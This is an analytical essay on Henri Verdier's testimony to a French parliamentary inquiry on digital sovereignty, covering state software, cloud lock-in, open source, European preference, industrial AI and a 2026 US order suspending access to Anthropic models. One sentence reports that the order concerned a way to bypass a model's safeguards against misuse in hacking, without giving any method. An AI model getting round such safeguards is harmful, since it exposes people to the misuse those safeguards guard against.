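Verdier's main objection was that Palantir makes itself indispensable by letting an agency store a hundred times more data than before. If the two sides then quarrel over prices, the company can threaten to withdraw a service that the agency no longer knows how to provide for itself. He hoped for European data-processing capacity, but not for "European Palantirs".

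On 16 June 2026 the prime minister announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir at the DGSI. The change removes the risk of an American order. Whether it also removes the risk Verdier described depends on how easily the DGSI could leave ChapsVision.

Chatelain worried instead that nothing guaranteed ChapsVision would stay French, since its chief executive had sold an earlier company to the American fund BlackRock. In the final Assemblée nationale report, she proposed that the state hold a golden share, which would let it veto the sale of strategic assets. This would keep the supplier French but do little about prices. She also proposed requiring escrow in public contracts, which comes closer to Verdier's concern. Under escrow, a third party holds what the customer needs to keep the software running if the supplier fails.

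### Tchap and FranceConnect

Verdier helped launch Tchap, a messaging service for civil servants, when he ran the state's digital directorate. He told the inquiry that it costs 11 cents per public employee per year, against 20 euros for the best commercial offer he had received, a ratio of about 180 to one. But he warned that the comparison was "not completely honest", because the offer was about ten years old and the service had since stabilised. He said the gap at the time was more like tenfold, which would put the state's cost then at around 2 euros.

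The 11 cents figure also depends on whom he was counting. If he meant the two million civil servants he called potential users, the total is 220,000 euros a year, or about 50 cents for each person who uses Tchap in a given month. That is still very cheap, but 220,000 euros would pay for only a handful of engineers, so the figure may leave out some of the work.

Verdier said that Tchap had 400,000 weekly users. In written answers quoted in the final Assemblée nationale report, the directorate gave a figure of 420,000 monthly users, up from fewer than 190,000 in 2024. Verdier rightly called this a reasonable success, though the prime minister helped by instructing public bodies in July 2025 to adopt Tchap.

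The FranceConnect login has spread much further. Verdier said that 40 million people use it daily, but the directorate counts 44 million users in total, so he probably meant that 40 million have ever used it. He recalled being struck that people in Britain could log in to some public services with a Facebook account, which might let Facebook see what they did there.

FranceConnect is closer than Tchap to Verdier's idea of a platform state and to the Indian model, because it supplies one component that many services rely on. Tchap is a finished product that does something private companies also offer, so it is more likely to annoy them.

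### Should the state write its own software?

The companies' best argument is that state tools take customers away from them. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told the inquiry in May 2026 that start-ups need a full order book above all (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). When a ministry adopts a state tool, French software firms lose a potential customer. The state can also order its staff to use its own product. Since early 2026, the government has wanted its departments to use only Tchap and two sister tools for video meetings and file transfers.

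The directorate has also sometimes acted in ways that would drive away a company's customers. In March 2024 it dropped Osmose, a collaborative platform that had 48,000 users the year before. An interior ministry official told the inquiry that his teams had lost 18 months to two years because the directorate stopped supporting an email project they had joined. In 2024 France's national audit office judged the state's office tools little known, little used and increasingly expensive. Chatelain thought that verdict was out of date, and several ministries praised the tools, but the interior ministry still could not use them for video meetings of more than 1,000 people.

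Verdier replied that an organisation that can no longer produce software no longer knows how to buy it. He had seen bills twenty times too high, and a ministry IT department of almost a thousand people that included two developers. He wanted the state to be able to shift a market when prices were absurd, for example by paying an open-source company to improve its product. He did not want it to replace the private sector or become a cloud provider.

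This is a strong case for employing programmers and for building a tool when the only offer costs ten times too much, but a weaker one for making the tool compulsory afterwards. If protected firms grow lazy, as Verdier believes, the teams that build protected state software probably will too.

### The right to leave

A contract clause that Verdier failed to get best illustrates what he means by autonomy. When he arrived at the directorate in 2015, a large cloud contract was about to go out to tender after three years of preparation, and he knew that no French company would bid. The clause would have required a migration test before signature, to prove that the state could move out of the chosen service within fifteen days. It was refused, but he did not say by whom. His account is the only source for this story, though it fits closely with his other views.

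The clause would have applied equally to American, French and German suppliers, so nobody could fairly have called it protectionist. But a test before signature would only have shown that an empty or nearly empty service was easy to leave. Leaving is harder five years later, after a ministry has built its applications around the supplier's own tools, so the state would have needed to repeat the test.

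European law has since moved closer to his position. The Data Act requires cloud providers to make data portable and services compatible, under rules on switching providers that took effect in September 2025. France has also set the fee for transferring data between cloud providers at zero.

### Commons on a small budget

Open-source software should make leaving a supplier even easier, because a customer can keep the code and hire someone else to maintain it. Verdier believes digital commons such as Linux and OpenStreetMap prevent any single company from seizing the whole system, although they do not let Europe control it either. They also appeal to emerging economies that are wary of depending on Europe.

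Verdier did not think an open licence was enough. The software also needs an active community and steady funding. Google gave Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, so many developers and so much money that, in his view, Mozilla became completely dependent on it. Vincent Thiébaut, a deputy who had worked with open-source tools, went further when the inquiry debated its conclusions. According to the Assemblée nationale, he said that open source guarantees neither sovereignty nor autonomy, since its users still rely on a contractor or an in-house team for every update, and maintenance is expensive for small firms. Thiébaut is right about the costs, although a customer can change contractors.

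As ambassador, Verdier backed the Digital Commons EDIC, a European consortium to fund such projects. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Luxembourg created it in late 2025 after three years of negotiation with Brussels, and seven others, including Poland and Flanders, have joined as observers. In 2026 the consortium is working on an operating system for office computers and a search tool that works across collaborative applications.

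The consortium has a small budget, which Verdier put at a few million euros. The final Assemblée nationale report repeats his estimate without giving a more exact figure. Germany's own fund for basic open-source components has 25 million euros. Chatelain wants France to pay more and to help the consortium set up a European version of the German fund. The consortium is still new, and so far it has shown little beyond the fact that five governments could agree on the idea.

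### How much preference is too much?

Verdier accepts some favouritism towards French cloud firms, and told the inquiry that "positive discrimination" or public purchasing could help them make substantial progress. But he opposed sheltering companies from all competition at prices far from the market's, because they would risk never finding another customer. He plainly thought ten times the market price was too much, but he gave no threshold and left open whether 20 or 50 percent more would be acceptable.

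His position therefore avoids protectionism only as long as someone keeps checking prices and quality. EU procurement rules also limit how far public buyers can favour European suppliers, so the discrimination he had in mind would need either new rules or criteria that do not mention nationality.

French politicians have since gone further. According to the Assemblée nationale, even before Macron's June 2026 call to prefer European technology, Le Hénanff told the inquiry that she wanted such a preference in AI, cloud, quantum computing and cybersecurity. She said France and Germany were working on criteria such as where a company's headquarters, data and staff are located. Chatelain proposed a "Buy European Act" that would also consider a firm's shareholders and where it creates most of its value.

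The European Commission's June package included a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Chatelain wants the negotiations to produce a European cloud security standard as strict as France's SecNumCloud, with public bodies required to use it for sensitive data. SecNumCloud requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and caps any single non-European shareholder at 24 percent. These requirements serve Poupard's aim of keeping the data under European law alone, although they look like a rule about nationality. They do not oblige a hospital to buy a bad product because it is French.

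Chatelain also proposes extending a European preference to software in general, which is harder to defend on those grounds. Much ordinary software holds nothing that a foreign court would want, and the preference would mainly send orders to European companies. The Commission published its proposals after Verdier testified, so he was not endorsing them. Chatelain's proposal to require open source in central government contracts by 2030 fits Verdier's argument better, because an American firm could still win those contracts by opening its code.

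### Rules that Washington dislikes

None of this replaces regulation, about which Verdier was less confident than he had been as ambassador. He called the DSA and DMA magnificent texts. He admired the DSA for making neither governments nor the EU the judge of truth and for letting companies choose their own methods. On visits to Dublin, where many of these companies have their European headquarters, he had found them calmly preparing separate terms of use for Europe and the United States.

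Then the politics in Washington changed. Verdier recalled J.D. Vance, now vice-president, threatening that the United States would leave NATO if the EU fined an American social network under the DSA. He did not expect this to happen, but he took it as a warning that Washington would answer a commercial dispute with unlimited reprisals in any other field. He said it was hard to know whether Europe's laws would withstand the pressure, and that Europe would need courage and would have to accept sacrifices.

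The evidence since then is mixed. In May 2026 Le Hénanff said that the Commission had punished the social network X for breaking European rules and should continue firmly. But the governments that will not use the blocking regulation for the ICC judges are giving in to the fear Verdier described, before any reprisal. Guillou told the inquiry that he worried less about a mass disconnection than about sanctions on individuals, including the European officials who enforce the DSA and DMA. Seeing what happened to him might make those officials hesitate to impose more fines.

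## Europe's capacity in AI: his proposals and events since

Verdier told the 2026 inquiry that the United States also exerts "ideological" domination over Europe. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he said Europe struggles to imagine its own path in AI because it is stuck in a race for size. He said people assume that one or two gigantic AIs with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and enormous data centres will inevitably win, but that China, India and many European researchers do not think AI's future lies that way.

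He gave no evidence for this, and China is a poor example because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with American ones on the same general tests. Silicon Valley benefits if Europeans believe only giants can compete, but that does not make the belief false. Only experiments can settle whether larger models keep improving. Verdier's argument is stronger if he means that European governments joined the AI race without asking what they needed from it.

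### Factories instead of chatbots

His alternative was industrial AI. He described large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as products for the market and for marketing. Borrowing a phrase from Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, he said Europe had a "boulevard" open to it in AI that transforms production. Such systems would learn from data that is not yet public and would need a new business model other than advertising.

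A glassworks, for example, could train a model on years of furnace temperatures and defect records to find the least heat needed to make good glass. An American laboratory cannot collect those records from the web, so European manufacturers have something to bargain with. They could also give the records to an American supplier in return for a better service, and become the kind of subcontractor Verdier warned about. He did not explain who would hold the data or why competing factories would share it.

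His description of language models was already out of date in March 2026. Businesses pay for them by subscription or by use, and rely on them to write software. The glassworks' engineers would probably use a language model to build their furnace model, so industrial AI does not end Europe's dependence on general models.

Verdier suggested, for example, using digital technology to cut the energy and raw materials that European factories consume by 30 percent. He gave no baseline, deadline or cost. Cutting materials would be harder than cutting energy, because most of the steel that enters a car-parts factory ends up in the parts, and software can help only by reducing scrap or designing lighter parts. Still, Europe could use the goal to judge its AI by something other than the size of its models.

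He also wanted more money for public research, which he said had kept supporting ideas that nobody else believed in. His example in the transcript is "Diffusion Large Language Models", which a few French and Canadian laboratories supposedly backed twenty years ago. No such models existed then, so he almost certainly meant deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI.

### The campus at Fouju

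Large models need large data centres, and foreign investors are paying for some of those in France. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy whose constituency includes Fouju, south-east of Paris, asked Verdier about a giant AI campus planned there. Saint-Martin said that MGX, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, was investing 35 billion dollars, but he gave no source for the figure. The American chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral AI, France's leading developer of language models, are also taking part. When Saint-Martin raised the risk of dependence at a public consultation, he was told that France accepted it because it had to catch up quickly. The digital ministry gave him the same answer.

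Verdier called this a permanent dilemma. He said that data centres are heavy physical infrastructure and are unlikely to leave the country overnight. France tries to keep its own companies independent while attracting foreign investors, "hoping not to get it wrong". He admitted that France had sometimes got it wrong, for example when France Télécom dropped its internet research in favour of the Minitel, a national network of home terminals.

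That is a fair account of the dilemma, but having the campus in France does not guarantee French control over what happens inside it. The chips at Fouju would keep running if relations with Washington worsened, but France would need American permission to buy the next generation. Euronews' *IA : face aux États-Unis et à la Chine* described France in October 2026 as following its own path with Nvidia's help. France has more control over the models, since Mistral is French, as long as Mistral keeps a guaranteed share of the campus's computing power.

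Chatelain reminded Verdier that extraterritorial laws can allow access to data held in a data centre in France, and asked what criteria would make a data centre sovereign. Verdier was answering several deputies at once and did not return to her question. His own test for cloud contracts, whether the customer can leave within a fortnight, would have been a good start.

### Governing AI by consensus

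Before he left office, Verdier also worked on AI as a diplomat. France held an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and Verdier was the envoy for global governance, one of five envoys with separate subjects. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* listed only seven countries as taking part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 as taking part in none. The organisers proposed to coordinate the existing bodies rather than create a single new one.

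Verdier ran the working group with Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups. The total of 52 members is lower than the 70 partners in the press kit. The members agreed that governance could mean voluntary commitments or open standards as well as laws, and that public infrastructure matters as much as written promises.

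The talks were inconclusive on the harder question of how to fit different countries' rules together. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, but the co-chairs did not publish it because it relied on the organisations' descriptions of themselves, which nobody had the means or authority to check. Singh and Verdier concluded that the world needs a system of AI governance, but they admitted that the group had not properly debated this, so the conclusion was their own view rather than a finding of the 29 states.

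Sixty-one countries, including China, backed the summit's closing declaration. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, The Wire reported. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories recognised a need for inclusive dialogue and "global reflection" on governance, which committed them to very little. Some critics complained that the summit had neglected safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Safety was mainly the responsibility of another envoy, Guillaume Poupard, so the complaint applies less to Verdier than to the French organisers as a whole.

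### Who should decide what AI is for

Verdier's later essay for the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, reads partly as an admission that Paris had not solved the problem. He writes that there is still no structured international governance of AI. The essay is undated, but he mentions that the G7 had met the week before. France hosted the G7 summit in mid-June 2026, so he probably published it in the second half of June.

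Verdier's main argument is that a handful of companies, investors and researchers are steering AI, and that governments have agreed on principles without changing the companies' course. He says Europe's efforts to catch up and to regulate both miss "the most essential point", that citizens should decide together what future they want. In March, he had complained that the EU's AI Act ran to 450 pages that nobody could explain any more, and blamed lobbyists for the complexity. His objection in the essay is more basic, because even a short, clear law would leave companies to choose AI's direction.

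He also argues that discussions of AI safety often focus on unknown existential risks and neglect present harms. His examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded welfare repayments, the formula used to grade British school-leavers, and a Dutch fraud detection system. Governments ran all three, and the first two used fairly simple calculations. These cases are strong reasons for independent checks and a right of appeal in public services. However, they are weak evidence against Silicon Valley and do not show that present harms were neglected because people worried about future risks.

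Verdier looks for solutions in countries that are drafting rules with the public. Colombian researchers and civil society groups are writing a bill, and the Dominican Republic is preparing a code of ethics in a similar way. He thinks the next two years will be decisive because governments are now signing contracts, and a supplier becomes very hard to remove once it is in place.

The essay and his industrial strategy can be compatible, since citizens could choose a goal such as the 30 percent cut and engineers could work towards it. But his definition of sovereignty requires that such decisions take effect, which is also a reason to catch up. A country without capable AI companies would still have to buy what others make, whatever its citizens decided. Industrial AI would also operate inside private factories, where citizens have little say, and he did not explain what part they or the workers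 would play.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. Access returned on 1 July.

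Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to LBC, so customers who reached the models through data centres in Europe immediately lost access too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford writes in her essay *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) that many European companies had begun to rely on the technology. No one has published a reliable estimate of their losses. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could switch to a weaker one.

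American customers also lost the models, which makes this an awkward example of an attack on Europe. The title of FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) refers to Silicon Valley's own lack of sovereignty. But the order discriminated by nationality, and Americans, unlike Europeans, could have kept Fable if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality that evening.

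In March, Verdier had spoken of reprisals and of people losing online services, but not of export controls on AI models. He did not discuss the order in the essay either, though he probably published the essay while the models were still unavailable. The order also complicates his contrast between safety and present harms, because a dispute about AI safety disrupted European businesses within hours. Washington cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking.

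Four days after the order, the French government began giving all civil servants AI tools built on a French model and barred them from using ChatGPT and similar services (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). It must have planned the change earlier, because equipping an entire civil service takes longer than four days. The tools reduce the risk of an American cut-off, but whether officials lose much by using them depends on how good the French model is.

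### How far behind is Europe?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published new rankings on 27 October. Its index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and 60 percent of it now comes from tests whose questions or answers are secret. In the table, "open weights" means the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines.

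| Model | Developer | Score | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 57 | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 50 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | Promised, not yet released |
| Best models already released | DeepSeek and Z.ai (China) | about 32 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 25 | Expected at the end of October |

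The last two scores are less certain than the others because they come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a report in the trade paper ActuIA. American companies have released newer models since October.

Mistral had scored 38 on the previous version of the index. Downing (2026) found in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that this was the best result outside the United States and China, though behind four Chinese developers. Twelve models with published or promised weights each scored 12 to 16 points lower on the new version, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Developers may have tuned the open models to well-known public tests, or the new coding and science tasks may suit the closed models better.

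With Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, Europe's leading AI company, Mistral, has joined the race for size that Verdier criticised, and it is well behind. But Mistral also competes by giving customers more control. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Customers who have downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US government orders.

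The same is true of the Chinese models, which score higher. A French company could run one on its own servers without sending any data to China, though it would have to check the model for security flaws and political bias. It would still depend on Chinese companies for the next version, and those companies can stop releasing their models' weights. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of its best model.

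### A laboratory for what comes next

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory committed to open science, with the European Commission's support. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will take on research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. Its programme goes "beyond large language models" and includes models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). Such a model might learn how objects move and collide, which would be useful for factory robots.

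EFAI's founders promise more than 1 billion euros to start with. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have committed 800 million euros over five years. The countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, which is a lot for researchers but little compared with Fouju, where one investor's reported contribution is about thirty times EFAI's starting budget.

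EFAI resembles what Verdier asked for in March, with public money for research and a group of willing countries that does not wait for the whole EU. It also fits his long-held preference for preparing for the next technologies. But it is not necessarily his idea, and it emphasises new kinds of model, while he focuses on factories' data. Some still describe AI as a race. At the same Paris summit, eight European groups formed an alliance to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

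The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It still needs approval as an EDIC. The digital commons consortium, which has the same legal form, took three years to negotiate, and the Commission has promised to go faster this time.

### How much access to the best models matters

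Verdier treats the largest models as one product among several. The case against him is that they have become a general tool for making other products. A German machine-builder with a weaker coding assistant than its American rival will take longer to develop everything, including industrial AI. The same applies to cybersecurity, which he ranked first among the dimensions of sovereignty. Anthropic said that security teams use such models every day to find and fix software flaws. If attackers have the best models and European hospitals do not, Europe's success in industrial AI will do little to make up for it. On this view, Europe's priority should be guaranteed access to American models, by treaty or contract, even if that means some dependence.

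But June showed that a contract offers little protection against an export order, and Europe is unlikely to be able to spend enough to catch up with the leaders. The 655 million euros that France announced for AI that month was derisory beside the hundreds of billions spent in the United States, according to Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026). A selective strategy would put that money where losing access would do the most harm. Companies could normally use the best American model and keep an open one installed and tested for emergencies. The open model wouldn't have to be as good, only good enough to keep a hospital or tax office working until access returned.

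That seems the better use of limited money, and it is close to Verdier's idea of autonomy as the ability to leave. But it requires Europeans to take the best models more seriously than he did in March, because a company must know what it gets from Fable before it can choose a substitute. It also becomes harder as the gap widens, because an office that gives an AI model a whole day's programming at a time may find that a much weaker one cannot do the job at all.
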